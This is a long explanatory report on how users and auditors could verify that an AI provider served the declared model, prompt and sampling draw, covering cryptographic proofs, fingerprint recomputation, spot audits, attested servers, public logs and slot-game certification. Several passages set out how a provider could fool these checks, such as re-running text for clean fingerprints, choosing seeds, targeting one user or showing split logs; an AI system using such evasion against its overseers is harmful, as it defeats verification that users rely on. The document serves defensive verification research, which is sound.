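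DeepProve proves that the whole finished answer was computed correctly. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, two openly available models, and the user can verify a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 300-token answer takes three and a half minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, so a 300-token answer would take about ten seconds. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters, so these speeds are a poor guide to how fast DeepProve would be with a current flagship model.

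Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle much larger models. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range, 71 to 93 times, measured against prefill, in which a model processes a finished text in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues note that models often process text three to five times faster in prefill than when they write it, so the overhead compared with writing the answer might be nearer 15 to 30 times. That is far lower than zkLLM's overhead, but still too high for proving every answer from a free chatbot.

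According to *Sable*, FlashProve works with a context of 1,024 tokens. That is fewer than 800 English words for the model's input and output combined. A system prompt, a few memory notes and three web pages would easily exceed it, and these inputs matter most for secret tailoring.

Another objection, from Song, is that systems such as zkLLM and FlashProve generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real services use rounded decimals. The two versions can produce different text when an answer is long or two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it delivered. Song's alternative checks random samples of the computation that the service ran and allows for rounding. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took 450 seconds to generate and about 10 milliseconds to verify on an ordinary processor.

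The tolerance is a serious weakness against manipulation. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. At the strictest setting for which Song gives costs, the limit is 10% of tokens and proving takes 6.6 times as long. A 300-token answer could still contain 29 improperly drawn tokens, and changing "Bairro" to "Castelo" takes only one or two. Song chose these limits to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. A provider working for an advertiser doesn't need to save computation and may have to change only a few words.

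### Running the model again

Anyone who has the weights can check a record by repeating the computation, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The checker feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which Ong and colleagues say can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generation at a few dollars per million tokens. Even at that price, checking a 2,000-token exchange would cost about a cent.

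Rounding makes it hard to reproduce an AI answer exactly. Computers round the result of every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, asked the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. A checker that required identical text would often accuse honest providers.

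Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, therefore compares numbers from inside the model and allows for small deviations. After every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, the checker accepted every honest run, even when the checker and the provider used different types of chip, and rejected every run with another model or an altered prompt. One altered prompt told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, which is close to the secret sponsorship that users might fear.

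A provider could still avoid detection by writing the answer with the secret advertising prompt, then running the text through the declared model with the declared prompt and submitting the fingerprints from this second run. Karvonen and colleagues note that any text would get a perfect score this way. The fingerprints prove only that the declared model processed the text at some point. This method wouldn't help a provider that wanted to save money, because it would still have to run the expensive model, but a provider paid by an advertiser could accept the expense of the second run.

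Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with the sampling seed. Their checker, Token-DiFR, recomputes the totals z from the table of hotels and measures how far the delivered token's total falls below the highest total. If the provider delivered "Castelo" where the seed required "Bairro", the shortfall would be −0.17 − (−0.94) = 0.77. Rounding normally changes which token has the highest total only when two totals are almost equal. In honest runs, over 98% of delivered tokens matched the token the checker computed.

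| Deviation from the declared settings | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Wrong seed | About 100 to 500 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | About 100 to 500 |
| Stored intermediate values rounded to 8 bits | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model on mixed chips | Not reliably detected by the standard score |

Many answers are 100 to 500 tokens long, so a provider that ignored the user's seed would soon get caught. One altered word is harder to detect, because a single token rarely provides enough evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, testing a million honest answers would produce 10,000 false accusations, so a checker should treat one failed test as a reason to test more. Even a real deviation may be innocent. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had gone unnoticed for weeks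 and had kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions included Thai or Chinese characters.

The allowance for rounding also gives a dishonest provider some freedom. If up to 2% of tokens can differ because of rounding, a 500-token answer may contain as many as ten places where the provider could pick the runner-up token and blame rounding. Each switch changes the rest of the answer, so the provider would have 11 versions to choose from, including the original. If the versions were independent, the sponsor's share would rise from 5% to as much as 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%. The real figure would be lower because the versions share their opening words, but each one could pass the check. Providers can remove most of this freedom by running software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results on identical chips. The checker can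 then require an exact match.

All these checks require the weights, so users of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude cannot run them. The provider would have to give the weights to an independent checker or run the checks itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found in March 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic gave developers only partial control even over the sampling settings. Checkers don't need a seed if they request answers at temperature zero, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave honestly only on those requests.

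### Spot checks

Proving every answer takes a lot of computation, so several researchers propose proving only a few. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and attaches a commitment to the logits to every answer. An auditor sends questions that look like an ordinary customer's, and reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. The provider then has to prove how far the committed logits are from those the declared model would produce at full precision. Using a different model produces much larger distances than rounding does.

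The extra record-keeping slowed the four models Guo and colleagues tested by 0.3% to 1%. Checking an audited answer on trusted hardware took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but this adds almost nothing to the total time if auditors check fewer than one answer in 100,000. When the provider swapped in a smaller model, the test flagged 42% to 99% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When the provider only rounded the weights to 8 bits, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3%. Guo and colleagues estimated that the false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000, extrapolating from a few thousand honest answers, none of which set off an alarm.

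A test that detects few cheating attempts can still catch a provider that cheats often. If a provider cheats on 10% of answers and the test recognises 1% of those, each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries, and they exclude attacks that increase the provider's computing costs. They also let the provider pick the random seed, so it could generate 16 answers, deliver the one that names a sponsor and pass the audit with genuine logits.

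Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, make the individual check much cheaper. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation. The checker picks one value in the output at random, then a random one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step the provider reveals the relevant numbers, and the checker tests whether

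aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights between them, and φ is a fixed function. Such a proof takes milliseconds to produce, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It distinguished models with different training, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. In one, the attacker swapped the most and least probable tokens and adjusted the other values to fit, but every attempt left measurable traces. The researchers say that cleverer attacks may exist. One random path finds a single changed value in a layer of N values with a probability of at most 1/N, so for a layer of 4,096 values, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Security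 against arbitrary cheating with language models remains an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so a company that keeps its model secret would not want to run thousands of checks a day.

### When the provider targets one person

Suppose a provider alters 1% of a million daily answers, and auditors check 1,000 answers picked at random. On an average day they will check about ten altered ones. Now suppose that the provider alters 200 answers in total, all of them to the same user. If auditors check one answer in 1,000, the chance that they check any of the 200 is

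1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes that an audit always recognises an altered answer. If it recognises only 42% of them, the lowest rate Guo and colleagues measured for a swapped model, the chance of detection falls to about 8%.

| Share of answers checked | 10 altered answers | 200 altered answers | 1,000 altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
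| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in 100 would nearly double the cost of processing the text, and would still catch no altered answers for nine out of ten people who each received ten of them. Ten altered answers may be enough to sway someone's decision about a mortgage or a medical treatment.

The auditors in *IMMACULATE* would do even worse than the table suggests, because they check only answers to their own questions. If the provider's software responds to something in the traveller's profile, an auditor whose profile lacks it will never trigger that response. Anchuri and colleagues mention the related problem of fairwashing, in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one for auditors. A provider that targets individuals gets the same effect without recognising the auditors.

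Auditors could instead sample real users' answers, but the provider must not be able to predict or influence which ones they pick. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to do this for any private collection of data. The owner commits to the hash of every item and registers the commitment with independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which neither the owner nor the auditors control, then determines the sample. The servers also prevent the owner from abandoning a draw it dislikes and starting again. Applied to a provider's log of answers, the scheme would stop the provider from steering auditors away from a manipulated user, but it would not make auditors any more likely to find one.

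Users would be more likely to catch manipulation if they could choose which answers to check. Suppose the provider altered 200 of a user's 2,000 answers. At one audit per 1,000 answers, auditors would check about two of them. If the user can demand proof of 20 answers picked at random, the chance of finding an altered one is about 88%, or higher if the user picks answers that are more likely to be altered, such as those about purchases. The provider would have to commit to every answer when delivering it, since it could not know which ones the user would later challenge.

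### Which of the four claims each method supports

| Method | Same system | Full input | Honest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | Yes | Yes, if it covers the selection of notes and pages and the user can read the personal items | Yes, if it covers every token and the seed includes the user's value |
| TOPLOC fingerprints | Only if the provider takes them from the run that wrote the answer | Same condition | No |
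| Recomputation with a user seed | Yes, for a checker with the weights | Yes, on the same conditions as a zero-knowledge proof | Mostly, though rounding leaves some freedom |
| Spot checks with *IMMACULATE* | Against widespread cheating to save money | Not for information that only some users' profiles contain | No, because the provider picks the seed |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Against a clearly different model | Not tested | No |

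None of these methods supports the conduct claim, even if users check every answer. The traveller who mentions sleeping badly would still be advised to book the Castelo, and the proof attached to that advice would be valid. Having the weights does not support the claim either, because nobody can work out a model's conduct from billions of numbers the way a dice player can calculate the house edge from the payout rule.

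## Attested hardware and public logs

Zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation test whether an answer follows from the declared model and input. Attestation instead uses a chip inside the provider's server to sign a statement of exactly which software the server has loaded. The user's device compares that statement with a public list before sending anything. The server runs at close to normal speed, whereas FlashProve multiplies the computation by at least 70, but users have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

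### From the chip to the user's phone

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter them. The details vary, but a connection to such a server goes roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
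2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running hash, Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(softwareₙ)). The final value is the measurement. Changing one character in any piece changes the measurement, and software that loads later can't undo this.
3. The server creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE. The chip signs the measurement, the public key and a random number that the user's device has just sent.
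4. The device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of software releases. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request with the server's public key.

A chip in the server signs a statement containing a measurement (a cryptographic hash) of the loaded software and a random number sent by the user's device. Only software with that measurement holds the key that decrypts the user's request. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old statement from before it changed the software. If the measurement covers the model file, the statement also shows which model the server loaded, provided the chip works as its maker claims.

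### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the system. Servers must delete a user's data after answering the request. Technical measures, not just policies, must enforce the guarantees. Apple's staff must have no special access, even during an outage. It must be impossible to single out one user's requests ("non-targetability"). Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run it ("verifiable transparency").

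Verifiable transparency supports the same-system claim. Apple records the measurement of every release in an append-only public log, publishes the software, and provides a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurement matches a release in the log. Apple would therefore have to list the altered software in the log before it could move the Lisbon traveller to an altered model.

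Outsiders may not be able to read the software as soon as it appears in the log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so a manipulative release could serve users for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. The phone also accepts any listed release. If the log lists two, a provider could serve some people with one and some with the other, and everyone's check would succeed. The claim that all users get the same system therefore also needs a rule that only one release is current at a time, except during short changeovers.

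Non-targetability makes it hard to direct a particular user to a particular server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, noted that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Each request carries a credential made with a blind signature. Apple's server signs the credential without seeing its serial number, so Apple can later recognise its signature but not the phone that received the credential. The phone encrypts the request for a small group of servers, chosen by a load balancer that doesn't know who sent the request. This works only if the relay company doesn't share addresses with Apple.

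Anonymous routing makes random spot checks much more useful against targeted manipulation. Suppose an attacker has secretly tampered with 10 of 10,000 servers. Each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching one of them, so a traveller who sends 2,000 requests will reach a tampered server about twice. To alter 200 of those answers, the attacker would need to control about a tenth of the servers and would also alter about a tenth of everyone else's answers. With a million answers a day, auditors who check one in 1,000 would find about 100 altered ones daily. If the provider could pick its victim, the same rate of checking would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the 200.

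It also supports the full-input claim. A server that can't identify the user can't look up a stored profile, so the note "spends freely" can reach the model only if the phone sends it, and the phone could show the user everything it sends. Assistants with long-term memory would have to store that memory on the user's device or encrypt it with a key that only the device holds. Apple's security guide now covers an agent that uses tools and keeps limited information between requests, according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, and someone has to check what that information can contain.

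Attested hardware also supports the honest-draw claim. If Apple can't read the replies, it can't generate ten and deliver the one that names the Castelo, unless the published software is written to do that.

### What outside researchers found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the software on Apple's devices and sent altered requests to the live service. In benchmark tests from December 2025 to March 2026, they found no sign that answers depended on earlier requests, which is consistent with the full-input claim.

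Some of the security checks did not work as documented. A "one-time" credential worked for two to five requests. The servers also accepted a longer-lived credential after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this. The credentials also include a value that could let the server processing a request link it to other requests from the same device. The value does not reveal a name, but software that stored it could build a profile. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

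None of these faults shows that Apple tailors answers. The missing signature check matters because people who read the source code would have believed that the live service performed it. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is switched off. A provider could similarly use a setting to switch on a dormant rule that favours sponsors, so the measurement has to cover settings as well as code. Apple's guide has a chapter on settings that Apple can change while its servers are running.

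Apple publishes source code for only some components, and its builds are not reproducible. When a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file as the provider, and can use a hash to confirm that the servers run the code that people have read. Otherwise, researchers have to work from machine code, which is much slower to understand.

A user can know exactly which program ran without knowing what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small imitation of Apple's service. They wrote two programs that process photographs and entered both in a log. For 27 photographs, both programs passed the attestation check and returned identical files, but one also secretly stored about 48 kilobytes per photograph. From that data, they could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly.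 The experiment shows that a phone that accepts any logged program would accept a dishonest one until somebody reads the program and reports the problem. It isn't evidence that Apple secretly stores users' data.

### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service with a similar relay and anonymous tokens. The user's device checks the first server it talks to, and Google's own systems check the machines behind that server against internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the application software before the software handles any requests. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Until it does, users have to trust that the internal values match the published hashes.

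Meta's WhatsApp uses a system called Private Processing for AI features such as message summaries. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the user's device compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by another company before it sends a request. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security assessment that Meta commissioned, identifies that company as Cloudflare and reports that the logs include hashes of the prompts given to the language model. A logged hash can show that every user gets the same system prompt, but it doesn't let users read the prompt.

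| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device checks | The server's measurement against the log | The first server only | The server's measurement against the log |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What the log covers | All code on the servers | Application software | Software images and prompts |
| What outsiders could examine | Software within 90 days and some source code | Audit summary and hashes | Audit reports and log entries |

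A second audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), lists weaknesses in WhatsApp's system. Outsiders could not reproduce the software images, attestations were not guaranteed to be fresh, and the system tracked attributes that might have made it possible to target users. These findings apply to the version the auditors examined, which Meta may have changed since.

At least one general assistant, Meta AI, now offers attestation. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes its private mode, which runs on Private Processing and uses Cloudflare's log. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so this is close to the case of an ad-funded chatbot that has to convince its users. Other companies could do the same without designing their own servers. Google Cloud offers developers tools that check a server's attestation before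 an app sends it any prompts.

### When a log shows different histories

A public log protects users only if they all see the same one. A dishonest operator could show the traveller's phone a log that includes a release favouring the Castelo, and show everyone else a log without it. The phone would find the release in its log and send the request, but researchers would never learn that the release existed.

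Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It then signs the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about log₂ n of them for n entries. For a million entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can detect whether the operator has deleted one.

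These proofs don't stop an operator from running two trees, because each would be internally consistent. But the trees would have different roots, so the traveller's phone could expose the deception by comparing its root with that of one person who sees the ordinary log. If the two logs are the same length and the operator has signed both roots, the conflict is also evidence that the operator can't easily explain. And the operator can never return the traveller to the ordinary log without detection. A phone that stores its last root would detect that the special release had disappeared, so the operator would have to maintain a separate log for that phone indefinitely.

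The comparison has to use a channel that the provider doesn't control. Witnesses offer a more dependable arrangement. These are independent organisations that sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and every phone demands k signatures. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, so together the two can collect at most n + f signatures. They need 2k. The trick therefore requires

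f ≥ 2k − n

With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would have to corrupt three of them.

Parts of this system already exist for other purposes. Browsers and phones use public logs to detect fraudulent website certificates, and Apple accepts such a log only if it doesn't present conflicting versions to different parties. Cloudflare audits the log of encryption keys that WhatsApp uses for private messages. An AI provider could ask organisations with this experience to act as witnesses for its software log.

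### Proof that a safeguard ran

A provider that won't reveal its whole system could still attest part of it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with guardrails, programs that check an AI system's answers for dangerous or false content. They put an open-source guardrail inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the TEE measured the guardrail. They then loaded the developer's private AI agent behind the guardrail, where the measurement did not cover it. For each answer r to an input x, the TEE signed the guardrail's measurement together with H(x, r), so a user could later confirm that this guardrail had handled this exact exchange.

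The researchers then tested whether the check could detect tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the answer itself in another 100, and the check detected every change.

| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer to a safety-test question | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
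| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Answer to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues give the average overhead as 34%, which matches the first two rows, but the average over all four is about 30%. Signing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of about $0.01, because the TEE needed a machine with more memory. The baseline was a tiny server, so the comparison is a poor guide to the added cost for a provider that already rents large ones. The language model ran elsewhere and the agent reached it over the internet, so the timings also don't show how much a large model would slow down inside a TEE.

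The researchers warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, the safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can also test misleading answers on a private copy until some get through. A filter for hidden advertising would have the same weakness, since a provider could test ways of recommending the Castelo until it found one that passed.

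The private agent is a bigger problem for the full-input claim, because it could contain a secret instruction to favour the Castelo. The attestation would still be valid, since it covers only the software that the chip measured. Fetched web pages pose a similar problem. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can prove that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data is true.

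### What users still have to trust

Anyone who extracts a signing key from a genuine chip can sign any measurement while running different software on an ordinary computer. Users therefore must trust the chip maker's design and its handling of keys. Some makers allow more outside checking than others. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Intel publishes the source code of its TDX modules, which isolate protected software on its processors, with extensive documentation and reproducible builds. Reproducible builds make the software easier to check but can't reveal a flaw in the chip itself.

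In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of some Intel and AMD chips. The makers replied that the chips were not designed to withstand such attacks. That position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but less reassuring when the suspected cheat is the AI provider, which owns the servers or rents them from a business partner and may be able to give its engineers as much time with them as they need.

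Providers can make physical cheating harder. Apple takes high-resolution images of its servers' components before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks that follow when the servers reach a data centre. In June 2026 Apple began extending its service to servers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware used there. It also describes a requirement for keys from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so that an attacker would have to defeat both vendors' protections. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) described the service in July as a preview running alongside Apple's own data centres. WhatsApp's auditors found that its attestations were not tied to Meta's own machines, so a compromised chip in someone's laboratory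 might have been accepted as one of its servers.

Users must also trust the software that does the checking. Apple writes both the server software and the phone software that inspects it, and a website that offers a chatbot would normally supply the checking code too. A provider could send one user a version that skips the check. Logging the app's releases as well as the server's would make this riskier for the provider, as would using a checking program from another company.

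Somebody also has to read the releases in the log to detect manipulation, although an unread log would still preserve the evidence for later. Even careful readers can check only the program around the model, not the behavior its weights produce.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Attestations, logs and witnesses all depend on digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

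The statement doesn't show that anyone can forge the signatures that today's chips use, but it doesn't rule this out, since signatures are among the things that protect the internet. The commitments and Merkle trees described here are probably sound, because SLH-DSA, one of the unaffected standards, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. This is only an inference, since commitments rely on some properties of hash functions that SLH-DSA largely doesn't need.

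If a widely used signature scheme failed, an attacker could forge an attestation without touching a chip, and the user's phone would accept it. Anyone could also produce two conflicting roots and accuse an honest log operator of fraud, and a provider could dismiss a signed record of a manipulative answer as a forgery. Moving to post-quantum signatures would prevent this, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Software can switch with an update, but chips with a signing method fixed at the factory may need replacing. Users who want to keep old records as evidence would need to have them logged or re-signed under the new standards before anyone can forge the old signatures.

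### Machine-checked proofs of server code

In May 2026 Apple published its code for two of the post-quantum standards, together with mathematical proofs that the code does what the standards require. This is formal verification, which means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. It used to take a great deal of labor, and the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now do much of this work.

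For an AI provider, the most useful theorem might be one about hidden information. Let v be everything the user can see, h everything else the provider knows about the user, and s the sampling seed. The server program F satisfies the full-input claim if

F(v, h, s) = F(v, h′, s)

for every v and s and any two values h and h′. In other words, replacing the traveller's secret profile with anyone else's never changes the answer. With a proof of this, nobody would have to search the code for a place where the profile slips in. If the proof applied to the exact software that the chip measured, the user's phone could rely on it automatically.

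People would still have to read the theorem. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, cautions that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes human experts. If h included the stored profile but not the user's internet address, the program could satisfy the theorem and still show more expensive hotels to people in rich neighbourhoods. But checking a page of definitions is far less work than checking a whole server.

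Existing proofs also cover much simpler properties, such as that code meets a published standard or can't crash with a memory error. Tracking personal data through an assistant that searches the web and calls other services is much harder. That gap may close quickly if AI keeps making proofs easier to produce. Easier proofs wouldn't settle the conduct claim, because nobody knows how to state it as a theorem. The equation lets the program use anything in v, including a worry that the traveller typed into the chat.

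## Certification of games by testing laboratories

Licensed online slot games rarely come with seeds and hashes that players can check. In Great Britain, a laboratory examines the game instead, with access to source code that players never see, and the company can't release the game until it receives a satisfactory report. An AI provider that refuses to publish its weights could similarly let a few outside specialists see everything, and everyone else would rely on their report.

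### From the studio to the regulator

The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) sets out the British procedure. The Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, keeps a list of approved test houses, and a games company picks one and agrees with it on the scope of the work. (Who pays the tester matters too, and comes up again under audits.)

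An invented slot game has three reels. Each reel has ten equally likely positions, of which one shows a seven, three show bells and six show cherries. Three of a kind wins.

| Result | Combinations out of 1,000 | Payout (times the stake) | Share of stakes returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 250 | 25.0% |
| Three bells | 27 | 10 | 27.0% |
| Three cherries | 216 | 2 | 43.2% |
| Anything else | 756 | 0 | 0% |
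| Total | 1,000 | | 95.2% |

The test house runs statistical tests on the random number generator, recalculates this table, reads the source code and plays the game. The company may release the game only after it files the test house's report with the Commission through an online register. Small lotteries are exempt from outside testing of their generators if they take no more than £250,000 a year in remote entries.

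### What the statistical tests look for

A chi-square test checks whether every reel position comes up as often as it should. It compares the observed count O for each position with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a faulty generator picks the first position 10% too often. In 10,000 draws, that position appears about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and the other nine about 989 times each. χ² is about 11, well below the 21.7 that a fair generator exceeds only once in a hundred tests, so the fault would probably go unnoticed. With 100,000 draws, χ² is about 111 and the generator clearly fails. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance how small a fault it wants to detect, and collect enough data to detect it.

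A generator can produce every position equally often and still be predictable, for example by running through positions 1 to 10 in order, over and over. A serial correlation test would catch this, because it checks for a relationship between one draw and the next. A runs test checks for streaks that are longer or shorter than chance would produce. The coupon collector's test counts how many draws it takes for every position to appear at least once, which should average about 29 for ten positions. An interplay correlation test checks whether the first reel's position can be used to predict the second's.

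These tests can't show whether the casino knows the numbers in advance. A generator would pass just as easily if the casino had picked its seed, as in the seed-selection trick. The laboratory has to check where the seed comes from, and it needs the code to do that.

### Why the laboratory also reads the code

Suppose a programmer has accidentally replaced one cherry on the third reel with a blank. Only 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 combinations now give three cherries, and the RTP falls from 95.2% to 88.0%. The company's calculation on paper still shows 95.2%. Simulated play exposes the error. The tester sets the game to play itself many times, and in this game the payout of a single spin has a standard deviation of about 8.1 stakes. After ten million spins, the measured RTP has a standard error of

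8.1 / √10,000,000 ≈ 0.0026

or about 0.26 percentage points. A shortfall of 7.2 points is impossible to miss.

Now suppose the code removes that cherry only for the one player in 10,000 known to keep playing after heavy losses. The average RTP falls by 0.0007 points, too little for any realistic simulation to detect. A tester's account would probably never trigger the rule, because it has no history of heavy losses. The rule is the gambling equivalent of the hidden note "spends freely", and the laboratory's best chance of finding it is to read the code.

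The GLI-19 draft from Gaming Laboratories International includes a source-code review for malicious code and "undisclosed switches or parameters". The laboratory would also get the means to compile the source code itself, and the result would have to be identical to the program the company submitted. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the software on Apple's servers.

*Gaming Device Control Programs*, the gaming machine standards from Ontario's regulator, AGCO, tells the reviewer to follow the code from the call for a random number to the result on the screen, and to confirm that nothing else changes the result on the way. Ontario doesn't require an outside laboratory for this. The supplier may authorise a reviewer who did not help develop the machine.

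Testers also force rare events such as jackpots to happen, because they might otherwise wait a very long time for one. They also play the game by hand for long enough to see most of the common prizes and check that the game pays them correctly. The British guidance gives an hour as an example.

### Changes after release

A certificate would be worth little if the company could alter the game the next day. The British rules divide updates into major ones, which may affect fairness and need outside retesting, and minor ones, which the company can test itself. The Gambling Commission gives these examples:

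| Update | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building the lists of symbols differently, to reduce the load on the processor | Major | The rules are the same, but the software applies them in a new way |
| Correcting the win calculation in a rare bonus situation | Major | The original code did not follow the game's rules |
| New sound format for iOS 9 | Minor | Only the sound files change |
| New hat colour for a character | Minor | Only the appearance changes |

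The first example shows how strict the test is. A programmer would call that change routine maintenance, but a mistake in it could alter the odds, so the laboratory has to test it. When a company updates a platform that serves hundreds of games, it must have a representative sample of those games retested.

The company classifies its own updates, in consultation with its test house. Because retesting is slow and expensive, the company has a reason to call a doubtful change minor. To catch this, an approved test house audits the company every year, checking whether it has classified its updates correctly and followed its own procedures for development, testing and release. The audit report must include any problems found, even if the company has since fixed them.

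The GLI-19 draft also requires the gambling system to hash its critical programs and settings at least once every 24 hours, and whenever the regulator asks, to confirm that they match the approved versions. A third party must be able to verify them independently of the system's own software. This matters because a dishonest operator could make its own system report a match. An operator could still, in principle, run a different program between checks, but attestation at every connection would make that harder.

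### Rules against adjusting the odds

Several regulators forbid games from changing the odds based on earlier play. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021) ban compensated games, defined as those that adjust the likelihood of winning "based on previous payouts or intake". An American federal rule, 25 CFR 547.14, covers Class II gaming, which is mainly bingo and similar games on tribal lands. The rule, as reproduced in LegalFix's *What are the minimum technical standards for electronic random number generation?*, bars the system from adjusting outcomes based on the "history of prizes obtained in previous games".

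| Rule | What must not affect the odds | Past payouts or the player? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-19 draft, 6.6.2 | Anything except the random numbers and the rules of the game | Both, by implication | Whatever the rules of the game provide |
| GLI-19 draft, 6.7.3 | Anything, since the probability must stay constant in paid games | Both, by implication | Changes that the game's artwork discloses |
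| GLI-19 draft, 6.8.1 | Past payouts | Past payouts | Whatever the rules of the game provide |
| Great Britain, definition of compensated games | Previous payouts or takings | Past payouts and stakes | Bonus rounds that start at random |
| Ontario, 9.2.5 | Anything, for example the size of the bet, the style of play or play history | Both, explicitly | None |
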